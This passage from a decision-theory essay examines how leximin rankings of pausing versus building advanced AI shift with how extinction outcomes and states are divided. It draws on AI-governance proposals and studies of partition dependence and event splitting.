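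Broome's principle seems to help if rationality requires the gap, because it treats the two extinctions as one outcome and leximin can move on to the next comparison. But this can lead to a circle. Suppose a stricter pause would delay the rival, so that everyone lived a year longer in s2 before the rival's AI killed them. Enforcing it would make life harsher in the other two states, which drop from 5 to 3. An extra year of life is plainly better than none, but it is too small an improvement to make rival extinction comparable with own extinction. The rankings are then as follows:

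- The stricter pause ranks above Pause, because its worst outcome is better.
- Pause ranks above Build, because their worst outcomes count as tied and 5 is better than 4.
- Build ranks above the stricter pause, because their worst outcomes count as tied and 4 is better than 3.

The principle has a problem even without leximin. It treats AI-caused extinction as the same outcome as rival-caused extinction now and as rival-caused extinction a year later, yet it treats the two rival-caused extinctions as different outcomes.

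Rationality probably permits some preferences between extinction a government causes itself and extinction a rival causes. But Hansson's condition can fail even if such preferences are permitted, because a government that can't compare the two outcomes can't say which is worst.

Martin Peterson proved that certain versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other attractive requirements. Some defenders of the principle replied that his proofs assume outcomes are always comparable. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains without that assumption. Stewart cites slowing AI research as a choice whose consequences are very hard to estimate, since it might help prevent extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives.

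One of Stewart's theorems shows that a precautionary principle conflicts with the requirement that making a worse outcome less likely, and a better one correspondingly more likely, improves an option. The principle rules out an option that is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, but rules out neither if they are equally likely to. Suppose two options carry the same risk of catastrophe, but one carries a smaller risk of a lesser harm. The principle permits both, while the requirement permits only the one with the smaller risk. This argument does not require all outcomes to be comparable.

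Leximin avoids this conflict by comparing the lesser harms, but only when the catastrophes tie. It can't do this if the catastrophes are incomparable, because then they don't tie.

### Choosing the labels to fit the ranking

If people may split outcomes whenever they like, the axioms of decision theory no longer forbid anything. Filipović gives the example of Herb, who cares only about the return on his investments. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counted as two outcomes, Herb's preferences would be as transitive as Maurice's, although they look foolish.

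Baccelli and Mongin illustrate the same worry with an example from Amartya Sen. Someone who politely avoids the largest piece of cake takes the middle piece from three, but takes the smallest when only the two smaller pieces are available. This violates the requirement that an option chosen from a larger set still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. If each piece is instead described by its rank in the set it belongs to, such as "largest" or "next-to-largest", the two sets have no option in common, and the requirement is met only because it never applies.

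Leximin can be abused in a different way. It still ranks Build and Pause after someone relabels the extinctions, but the ranking depends on the labels. Officials who want to build can say that being killed by an enemy is slightly worse, and officials who want to pause can say that dying through one's own fault is slightly worse. Neither group has to dispute a fact about AI or change any other number in the table.

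A principle for individuating outcomes should prevent this. Dreier objects that Broome's principle is too lenient, because an unusual preference that might make someone's choices reasonable doesn't help if the person never had it. For Maurice's defence to work, he must actually care about cowardice. This suggests that two outcomes are different exactly when the person choosing actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin favour this version if they have to choose one, though they think no such principle solves the deeper problems with redescribing outcomes.

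On this version, two different outcomes are never equally bad. If the government has no preference between kinds of rival extinction, Pause's list is 0, 5 rather than 0, 0, 5, and outcome-set leximin favours Pause. But it is hard to find out what someone prefers. Baccelli and Mongin separate whether a person draws a distinction from whether they rank the two sides of it, and the many people in a government may differ on both.

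Dreier suggests asking about choices that could never arise. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", but he can imagine which he would prefer, and his answer helps show whether his explanation is sincere. Similarly, one could ask officials which they would prefer if the only two futures were extinction by a rival's AI and extinction by their own.

Mamou argues that such answers are neither necessary nor sufficient to vindicate someone's preferences, since a person can give the expected answer for an unrelated reason. For example, an official might choose death by a rival's AI because it seemed likely to be quicker, rather than because of responsibility. Filipović adds that Herb could also pass the test.

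Mamou would instead include in the description everything that matters to the person choosing, and leave the question of which descriptions are legitimate to a separate theory. Filipović replies that Herb's feelings matter to Herb, so they would have to be included too. Excluding them requires a judgement about which feelings may count, which no consistency requirement can provide. Filipović would rather not split outcomes at all, and would accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some areas of life.

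The philosopher Schwarz thinks part of the dispute is about terminology. In his reply to Baccelli and Mongin, he regrets that people use "decision theory" for quite different projects, since "utility" may cover only material goods in one and far more in another. A table that records only deaths and lost futures does not show whether the government's own actions or a rival's caused the extinction, but a table of everything the government cares about might.

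Applying leximin here requires an ethical judgement about whether extinction is worse when a government is responsible for it. A government could make that judgement and defend it openly, but it can't derive the judgement from leximin, which takes the order of the outcomes as given.

### An outcome that cannot follow from Pause

Finer labels also create combinations that make no sense. Savage's theory of subjective probability requires people to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even those no one could choose. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. *Decision Theory* gives the example of lemonade, which is better on hot days, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", not just "lemonade". But then the theory requires people to rank an option that leads to lemonade in hot weather on a cold day.

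Own extinction causes the same problem. Pause can't lead to it, because the companies build nothing, and no option can lead to it in s2, where the companies' AI would be safe. Yet the symmetry conditions that Maskin and Gustafsson use involve swapping outcomes between states. Swapping Build's outcomes in s1 and s2 gives an option that leads to a standoff in s1 and to own extinction in s2. If extinction is a single outcome, it is at least possible in s2, since Pause leads to it there, but if own extinction is a separate outcome, the swapped option is contradictory.

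Dreier has argued that such impossible options matter less than they seem to. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids them by ranking only what the decision-maker considers possible, but it relies on probabilities, which this government doesn't have. The government could also restrict symmetry to options that make sense. Symmetry would then not cover swapping own extinction into s2, so it would hold there vacuously, like the rule about cake.

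A government that separates the two extinctions can still use leximin, since it can still sort the outcomes and compare them. But the separation weakens the argument for doing so. Maskin's proof that leximin is the only rule that meets his requirements relies on comparisons between options with swapped outcomes. If the two extinctions are separate outcomes, some of those options are impossible, and the government can appeal to the proof only if it includes them in its comparisons.

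How outcomes are labelled can also affect the list of states. If a government counts extinction through a foreign government's AI and extinction through a secretive company's AI as different outcomes, it must divide s2 in two under Gustafsson's proposal for telling states apart. If it also considers all extinctions equally bad, state-counting leximin then favours Build.

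## One pause failure or several

Dividing s2 by who the rival is gives Pause a second catastrophic state, but Pause fails the same way in both because somebody else builds an unsafe AI while the government's own companies stand idle. People who study pauses also worry about other failures, and a government that takes those failures seriously has to decide how many there are.

### How a pause could end in catastrophe

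In the pause failure already in the table, a rival keeps building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a worldwide halt with inspections, which would ban the largest training runs and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 high-end AI chips (together worth about $500,000) outside monitored facilities.

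*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that secret research on algorithms would be much harder to detect than a new data centre. The essay cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up after 8 · log₂(10) months, a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up after about four and a half years. According to the essay, though, algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause.

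A pause could also allow AI capability to jump suddenly if the pause collapses. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The deal holds back AI software while the supply of computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to keeping a fire outside the city gates while filling the city with flammable structures. If the deal collapsed, the extra computing power could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. If each tenfold increase in computing power makes the explosion about five times faster, it would be about 5² = 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 5⁴ ≈ 600 times faster after a collapse in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would then take about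 two weeks after the 2033 collapse and less than a day after the 2040 one.

A pause that also froze chip production would create less of this risk, but even an orderly ending carries some. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who are confident that nobody will renew a fixed-term agreement can spend the time before it expires preparing to restart.

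Finally, the pause could break down into conflict. Bostrom worries that countries would accuse one another of cheating, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres may be needed to enforce any agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the 2040 scenario's writers, describes breakdown as the most underrated danger. It cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. The post puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20%.

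Most of these failures would not necessarily kill everyone. A secret project might produce a safe AI, and a broken agreement might only lead back to racing. The table uses only the versions that end in extinction, so from here on the name of each failure refers to that version.

### Why "the pause fails" is not a state

Like "a rival builds an unsafe AI", "the pause fails" is not a proper state, so it should not have its own column. It depends on what the government chooses, because a pause can fail only if the government pauses instead of building.

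Columns that depend on the choice can lead to absurd results. Suppose the government used "extinction" and "survival" as its states and, to keep things simple, left out the standoff:

| | Extinction | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 9 |
| Pause | 0 | 5 |

Build is at least as good in both columns and better in one, so strong statewise dominance seems to require building. This would seem to be so even if building were almost certain to kill everyone and pausing almost certain not to. The table is flawed because the government's choice of row affects which column it ends up in.

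The remedy is to restate each failure as a fact about what would happen:

- A rival would build an unsafe AI in secret if the government paused.
- If the government paused, the pause would end in a sudden release of capability that nobody could control.
- If the government paused, the agreement would break down into a war that nobody survived.

The government can build and still be in a state where all three are true, though it would never find out. There may be no fact about how a pause that never began would have ended, but the table must still include an outcome for Pause in every state.

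"AI goes wrong" needs the same treatment. The risk depends on how people build AI, which is why Amodei rejects the idea that it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. So the fact behind s1 is that the AI would be misaligned if the companies built it the way they currently intend to. Building it more carefully would be a different option and would need its own fact.

The rival's behaviour may also depend on the government's. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains that countries that can't check one another's research may each continue in secret because they expect the others to. A rival might always build, never build, build only if the government pauses, or build only if the government builds. These are the four kinds of rival when the government has two options. With three options there are eight, since the rival may respond differently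 to each.

The current argument about pausing AI research is partly about what kind of rival China is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. Amodei objects to pausing partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. What China would do if the United States paused is the right kind of fact for defining states of the world, although neither Lifland nor Amodei can observe it in advance.

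### Crossing the facts

Once the failures are yes-or-no facts, we can build the states mechanically by listing every combination of answers. If each of the two options can fail in one way, there are four combinations.

| | Neither is true | Companies' AI would be misaligned | Rival would build in secret | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Pause | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

This table adds the state where both dangers are real, which was assumed impossible in the original. Each option is catastrophic in two states, so leximin compares their next-worst outcomes and again favors Pause.

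Now add the sudden release of capability as a second way for Pause to fail. Every combination splits in two, making eight.

| Companies' AI would be misaligned | Rival would build in secret | Pause would end in a sudden release | Build | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 9 | 5 |
| No | No | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 4 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | 5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
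| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Build is catastrophic in four states and Pause in six, so Build wins.

The general formula is simple. An option with $k$ listed failures avoids catastrophe only if all $k$ facts are false, which happens in one of the $2^k$ combinations of answers. The other option's facts multiply the number of states but don't change this proportion. The option is therefore catastrophic in a share of the states equal to

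$$1 - 2^{-k}.$$

| Listed failures | Share of states that are catastrophic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 93.75% |

If Build has $m$ listed failures and Pause has $n$, there are $2^{m+n}$ states. Build is catastrophic in $2^{m+n} - 2^n$ of them and Pause in $2^{m+n} - 2^m$. The option with the longer list of failures is therefore catastrophic in more states, so state-counting leximin always ranks it lower.

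This might seem reasonable, because discovering a new way for a pause to kill everyone is bad news about pausing, unlike splitting a state into two identical halves. In the four-state table, Pause had a 5 wherever there was no secret rival. If a sudden release is possible, some of those 5s should have been 0s, and the longer list corrects them.

But the calculation gives the same result when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose the government replaces "a rival would build in secret" with two facts, "a foreign government would build in secret" and "a company would build in secret". At least one of these is true exactly when the original fact is. Crossing them splits the original "yes" into three combinations but leaves "no" as one, so Pause's catastrophic share rises from 50% to 75% and Build wins. An official could also bring the share back down to 50% by merging every failure into "a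 pause would end in extinction one way or another", however many dangers that phrase covers.

So the option whose failures someone has described in more detail loses. The failures above are sorted by what goes wrong, but someone could instead sort them by how the agreement ends. Finke discusses expiry, withdrawal by a member, and a country outside the agreement catching up. People may disagree about how an agreement ended even after the event. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, so an observer could call it a withdrawal or a violation.

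The number of failures also doesn't track how dangerous an option is. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* names two major risks of a slowdown, breakdown and secret projects, but puts the chance of a great future at 50% after a crude ten-year slowdown and 20% without any slowdown. A government that crossed those two risks with the single risk of misalignment would rank building first, contrary to the author's judgement.

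This gives people a reason not to look for flaws in the policies they support. The AI Futures Project already complains that advocates rarely write out in detail how their own proposals would play out, because doing so might expose problems, and that doing it for a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. Leximin with crossed facts would make that gain very large, because a critic would only need to find one more way for the rival's policy to fail than the rival had found for the critic's. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a government treated these as fourteen ways to go extinct, which Bostrom does not, Pause would be safe in only one of every 16,384 states.

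The option with more failures on its list still loses even if some failures exclude one another, as when the deal either collapses in a war or lasts until it expires. If an option has $k$ failures and at most one of them can be true, there are $k + 1$ possibilities and the option is catastrophic in $k$ of them, a share of $k/(k+1)$. With two failures, that is 67%, compared with 75% when every combination is possible. Removing the impossible combinations lowers the share, but it still rises with every failure on the list.

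### Telling states apart by their outcomes

Gustafsson's principle for states appears to limit how finely states can be divided. Under this principle, two states are different if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Two states would then seem not to differ merely because there is life on Mars in only one of them, or because a rival is foreign in one and domestic in the other.

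A simpler version would consider only the options available to the government and merge any identical columns of the table. With Build and Pause as the only options, the two halves of s2 have the same outcomes, 4 and 0, so they count as one state. The other columns all differ, so the original three states remain and Pause ranks above Build. Splitting a state into duplicates could never change the ranking, because the duplicates would be merged again before leximin is applied. The impossibility theorem implies that some other condition must fail, and here expansion consistency fails.

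Suppose diplomats propose a verified pause that gives inspectors access to every AI company in the countries that sign. If the secret rival is a company, the inspectors find it and shut it down after a crisis, an outcome the government values at 3. If the rival is a foreign government that never signed, the inspectors have no access and everyone dies. In s1, the inspectors discover that the companies' AI was dangerous, which makes up for the burden of the inspections, so the outcome is 5. In s3, they find nothing, and the burden reduces the outcome to 4.

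| | s1 | s2, secretive company | s2, foreign government | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Pause | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Verified pause | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The verified pause has different outcomes in the two halves of s2, so they now count as two states. From worst to best, the lists are:

- Build: 0, 4, 4, 9
- Verified pause: 0, 3, 4, 5
- Pause: 0, 0, 5, 5

Build now ranks first, the verified pause second and Pause last. Before the diplomats spoke, Pause ranked above Build, so the offer of a better-enforced pause makes the government switch from pausing to building. If the other countries then refused to admit inspectors, the verified pause would no longer be an option, the two halves of s2 would merge again, and the government would go back to pausing.

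This violation of expansion consistency is harder to excuse than discarding an option when a new one dominates it. We do learn something about Pause from the verified pause, namely that inspections could save everyone from a secretive company. But the verified pause doesn't dominate Pause, because it does worse in s3, and nothing about Build has improved. The ranking changes only because leximin now counts s2 twice.

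Gustafsson anticipated this problem, so his principle refers to possible options, not just available ones. If a verified pause is possible, s2 consists of two states whether or not anyone has proposed such a pause. The list of states and the ranking of Build and Pause then stay the same when options become available or unavailable.

This approach requires a huge number of states. Gustafsson concedes that, for almost any way of splitting a state, some possible act would probably have different outcomes in the two parts. For example, Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 chips, but an agreement could just as well set the limit at 15 or 1,000. For any two secret projects of different sizes, some possible limit would catch the larger one and miss the smaller. So if catching a project could prevent extinction, every size of project needs its own state.

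Finke recommends requiring countries to give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a large AI data centre. The members could then leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider began building one. If two outsiders would take different amounts of time to build one, some notice period would be short enough to deal with the slower outsider but too long for the faster one. Distinguishing outsiders by construction time therefore increases the number of states again.

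Even life on Mars becomes relevant again, because "Build if there is life on Mars, and otherwise pause" is a possible policy, though a foolish one, and in s1 it leads to extinction or survival depending on whether there is life on Mars. Splitting states this way does no harm, since it divides every state equally, but the details of a secret project divide only some states. If s1 and s2 each have infinitely many parts, both options have infinitely many catastrophic states, and counting can't determine which has fewer, even when one option is catastrophic in only some of the states where the other is.

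### Grounds for stopping

A government that wants to use leximin must therefore stop splitting columns somewhere between those its current options happen to distinguish and those that all conceivable options would distinguish. It could decide where to stop based on the causes of the failures, the evidence about them, or the policies that might address them.

Failures could be divided by cause, so that two would count separately only if preventing one would leave the other in place. This fits the two kinds of rival fairly well, because shutting down a secretive company does nothing to stop a foreign government. It also makes the list somewhat harder to pad, since an analyst couldn't add a failure merely by describing an old one in new words.

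The other failures are harder to divide into separate states, because Forethought describes them as parts of one process. With stored-up computing power, a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week. Each side fears that the other will try this and is tempted to move first, which makes the pause unstable. If the pause collapses, the same computing power speeds up the race that follows. These could count as one failure, because the stored-up capability contributes to all of them, or as three. Without the extra computing power, a secret project and a breakdown would both be less likely and probably less deadly, but neither would be impossible. Leximin requires a whole number of states, even though the failures' causes can overlap to any degree.

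If the government divided possibilities by evidence, it would separate two of them only if it could have evidence about one that was not equally evidence about the other. Chip records and power consumption can reveal a secret project, while relations between the signatories are better evidence of whether the deal will break down. The team behind the 2040 scenario studied the two separately. One member estimated that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and another estimated how likely the deal was to break down.

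But evidence of this kind also bears on how likely the failures are. Someone who accepts the estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* doesn't need to count states. Someone with no evidence has no such basis for separating s1 from s2, let alone the halves of s2. There may be cases in between, where the evidence shows that two dangers are distinct but gives no idea of their size. Even then, it would be odd for the decision whether to build to depend on such thin evidence.

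Policy-based grounds are more promising. The government would first list the policies it might realistically adopt, then give two states separate columns only if one of those policies would turn out differently in them. The list would include policies that aren't currently available, so the states wouldn't change whenever an option was withdrawn, as they did when the other countries refused inspectors.

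The list would contain more than Build and Pause. Bostrom models a developer who has a system of unknown riskiness and tests it each time safety work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth. Riskier systems are more likely to fail a test. The best policy in his model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Lifland's proposal also depends on what happens, since it involves pausing, negotiating, and resuming slowly only if China seems determined to race regardless.

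Each of these policies divides the states differently. A policy of launching only after passing tests has different outcomes depending on whether the tests would reveal the misalignment, so it splits s1. Build goes ahead either way, so it leads to extinction in both halves. If the testing policy is on the list and the verified pause isn't, Build has two catastrophic states and Pause has one, so Pause wins. If only the verified pause is on the list, Build wins. If both are, Build and Pause have two catastrophic states each, and Pause wins because its next-worst outcome is 5 and Build's is 4. Lifland's policy would divide s2 again, between a rival who would negotiate and one who would not.

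Fixing the list of policies in advance makes the ranking harder to manipulate afterwards, but whoever draws up the list can still decide the ranking. The list also can't stay fixed for long, because people keep inventing policies. The more serious objection is that having more remedies counts against the option they would improve. Every measure that works against some rivals and not others splits s2 further and gives the plain Pause another catastrophic state. A government with many ways of dealing with rivals and almost none of dealing with misaligned AI would therefore divide s2 finely, leave s1 whole, and choose to build.

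## How lists of catastrophes are drawn up in practice

A government that doesn't want to divide the states itself could borrow a list of scenarios from AI researchers. That would make the ranking less arbitrary only if other careful authors would have stopped dividing at the same point, and there is little sign in the researchers' published lists that they would.

### MIRI's four trajectories

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

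- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project.** The US government races to build superintelligence first and to control AI worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies go on developing AI with little government involvement.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to sabotage projects that go too far.

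They compare the trajectories by four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in, meaning something like a permanent global dictatorship. They conclude, as does MIRI's *Summary*, that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk, but they do not conclude that a halt is safe.

Barnett and Scher drew up the trajectories to organise about 400 research questions. They call the trajectories illustrative and expect actual events to combine features of several. They include the national project, which they consider reckless, because other people advocate it. They don't propose treating the trajectories as states. The trajectories would make poor states because the government helps to bring about a halt by choosing Pause.

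Suppose a government counted each dangerous trajectory as one way for an option to fail and ranked the option with more failures lower. If the national project, Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage all count as building, Build has three failures and Pause has none, so Pause ranks higher. But Barnett and Scher also describe sabotage as creating a halt through threats, which makes it a kind of pause and leaves Build with two failures and Pause with one. MIRI expects that Light-Touch may end up resembling the national project with companies in charge, and merging those two leaves one failure each. If the government then counted threatened sabotage and actual sabotage separately, Pause would have two failures and Build would rank higher.

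The paper also rates how much of each risk a trajectory involves. The last three columns below count the risks that reach a given rating.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | High | Mid or high | Low or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | 2 | 4 | 4 |
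| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If only high ratings count, the national project has more failures than Light-Touch, and if middling ratings count too, it has fewer. The halt has the fewest either way. But a rule without probabilities can't set a low risk aside, because the catastrophe is still possible. All four trajectories then have four failures each, and the ratings, on which the case for a halt depends, drop out. (These counts also treat the four catastrophes as equally bad, which is doubtful.)

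Barnett and Scher's paper treats failures unevenly. They list seven challenges for a national project, such as keeping the US lead, avoiding war and preventing a power grab. Failing at some of them would be catastrophic, but failing to overcome hardware limits might only mean that nobody builds superintelligence. Their diagram of how one trajectory could lead to another leaves out failures, because in it they assume that the world avoids catastrophe at each step.

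### Lists that argue for a policy

Scher and colleagues, who propose a worldwide halt with inspections, divide the dangers of building AI differently, into five categories: economic disruption from rapid automation, war, misuse, extreme concentration of power, and AI that permanently disempowers humanity. They think humanity would probably survive the first four. They also list five drawbacks of their proposal. It would give up some benefits of AI, open some paths to authoritarianism, end the US lead, risk leaking sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

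Counting every entry equally would give building and halting five failures each, which is absurd when building's list includes extinction and halting's includes stock market losses. Counting only extinction gives building one failure and halting none. But Scher and colleagues, who argue for a halt, also discuss three ways it could fail to prevent superintelligence: countries outside the agreement, secret projects and better algorithms. They don't list these as drawbacks because the agreement is supposed to solve them. If each could end in extinction, halting would have three failures and building one, so leximin would favour building.

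Bostrom's paper also goes into more detail about pausing than about launching. It lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire, but represents the risk of launching with a single probability of disaster. Bostrom does not treat all fourteen as fatal, and neither he nor Scher and colleagues suggest using the entries on their lists as states.

| List | Purpose | Failures of building | Failures of pausing | Ranked higher |
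|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher, with all three dangerous trajectories as building | Organising research questions | 3 | 0 | Pause |
| Scher and colleagues, drawbacks only | Arguing for a treaty | 1 | 0 | Pause |
| Scher and colleagues, with problems the treaty must solve | Arguing for a treaty | 1 | 3 | Build |
| Bostrom | Deciding when to launch | 1 | 14 | Build |

Two of these papers come from MIRI, so they are weak evidence about how the whole field divides the dangers, but they are better evidence about how a paper's purpose affects its list. Barnett and Scher worked on both in the same year and with much the same view of AI, yet one has four kinds of catastrophe and the other has five. A research agenda needs headings under which questions fit, while a treaty proposal needs reasons that might persuade governments with different worries. Scher and colleagues point out that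 one can support a halt without being concerned about misalignment.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

Engineers often list failures in a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Even for a machine made of physical parts, somebody has to decide how to structure the tree and how detailed to make it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that this takes educated intuition. One of their examples is a nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling its core. A tree could have had a branch for each system, but a single fire damaged all five because the builders had not separated the control cables.

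*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how the choice of branches affects people's judgments. Students estimated how many of every 100 delays from a car failing to start were due to each cause in a tree. One group saw six causes and "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. Students who kept the missing causes in mind would have added those causes' share to "all other problems". The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

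| Group | Causes removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nothing were forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students gave most of the missing share to the causes that remained on the tree. In the group of 29, for instance, the battery's share was 43%, compared with 26% among students who saw every cause. Mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as students. Presenting one branch as two also made it seem more important, although adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

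The Build and Pause table's version of "all other problems" is s3, which is based on the assumption that nothing else goes wrong. An official who is no better than the mechanics at noticing omissions might well accept that assumption.

### Probabilities that follow the categories

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a more general bias called partition dependence. People's probabilities are biased towards an equal split over whatever categories the questioner offers. They argue that people start from an equal split and adjust it too little.

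*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which members of the Decision Analysis Society, a group of academics and practitioners, judged how likely the society's size in five years was to fall in each of five ranges. When "more than 1,000 members" was one of the ranges, its median probability was 12%. When the experimenters divided it into four of the five ranges, the median total for those four was 27%.

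In another experiment, business students estimated how likely two stock indexes were to end the year in each of four ranges. The ranges either included "4,000 or below" as a single range or divided it into three. For the NASDAQ, which the students knew fairly well, dividing it raised the median probability of "4,000 or below" from 25% to 50%. For the Jakarta index, which most of them knew nothing about, the probability rose from 25% to 75%, exactly as it would if they had considered all four ranges equally likely.

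*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a mixture of an equal split and the person's own assessment of the event. In a simple version, an event that covers $k$ of $n$ categories gets the probability

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{k}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,b,$$

where $b$ is the probability the person would give without the bias and $\lambda$ is the weight on the equal split. Since $b$ doesn't depend on the categories, two judgments of the same event are enough to find $\lambda$:

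$$\lambda = \frac{P_2 - P_1}{k_2/n - k_1/n}.$$

If we treat each pair of medians as one person's judgments, $\lambda$ is 0.50/0.50 = 1 for the Jakarta index, 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 for the NASDAQ, and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 for the society's membership. The society's members would then have given a probability of about 9% without the bias. The paper uses its model to propose a way to reduce partition dependence and gives preliminary evidence that it works.

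People judge a group of possibilities more likely when each has its own branch, but not when the question merely names them. Fox and Clemen found this by asking how likely it was that the next top-ranked business school would be one other than Wharton, and either naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the question or giving each school its own branch.

State-counting leximin doesn't estimate probabilities, so this bias can't affect it. But it gives every listed state equal weight no matter how much the decision-maker knows, whereas people rely less on the categories when they know more about the subject.

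### Event splitting in choices

A list might change people's judgments of likelihood without changing what they choose. Economists have studied choices separately, using lotteries. Humphrey (2001), in *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?*, describes an event-splitting effect, which occurs when dividing an event in which one lottery pays something and another pays nothing makes the first lottery more attractive relative to the second. The split of s2 has the same structure, because in s2 Build leads to a standoff and Pause leads to extinction. If people reacted to this split as they do to splits in such lotteries, they would move towards Build, as the leximin ranking does.

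In earlier experiments, people seemed to care about which payoffs of two lotteries fell in the same state. But those experiments had not controlled for event splitting, which changes the number of states in which a payoff appears. In *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested the two effects independently and found that the apparent effect of how payoffs were matched was largely due to event splitting.

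The event-splitting effect may arise because people like seeing more winning entries or because they dislike seeing more zeros. Humphrey still found the effect in some cases after controlling for the dislike of zeros, but not in all, which suggests that this dislike explains part of the earlier results. The reversal under leximin also depends on zeros, since it comes entirely from Pause's extra 0. Lotteries are otherwise different, because a zero in a lottery only means winning nothing, and splitting an event there leaves its total probability unchanged.

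Later work has produced weaker and more mixed results. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) used 603 Americans to repeat four studies from 2003 in which the wording of a question suggested how to divide the possibilities. For example, "Sunday will be hotter than any other day" suggests two possibilities, while "the hottest day will be Sunday" suggests seven. Most of the effects on judged probability reappeared. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that seven of the eleven effects were smaller than in the original and two were indistinguishable from zero.

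The effect on choices was less reliable. In the original study, 23% of people took a risky bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% did when it suggested more, but the replication did not consistently support this result. In three experiments with 300 participants, Zax, Bass and colleagues also found no clear evidence that dividing sweets among bowls changed which ones people took (*Partition dependence in consumer choice*). They do not dispute partition dependence in general, and Ding and Feldman mention a successful replication of the research that Zax and colleagues were testing.

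These experiments tested how people judge likelihoods and make choices, and none tested leximin. But they suggest how an advocate could use a list to sway readers without writing anything false. Someone who wants the government to build could list each kind of rival separately and put every cause of misalignment into a single entry. Readers might then take the rivals more seriously and overlook whatever the list omits, even if nobody used the entries as states in a leximin ranking.

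## Rules that do not depend on how states are divided

Since careful authors draw up different lists of catastrophes, a government might want a rule that ranks Build and Pause the same way on all of them. Maximin is such a rule, but it ranks the two equally. The impossibility theorem implies that any alternative will have a drawback too. The government could ignore how many catastrophic states there are, leave some options unranked, or use information about how likely the states are.

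### Comparing only severity

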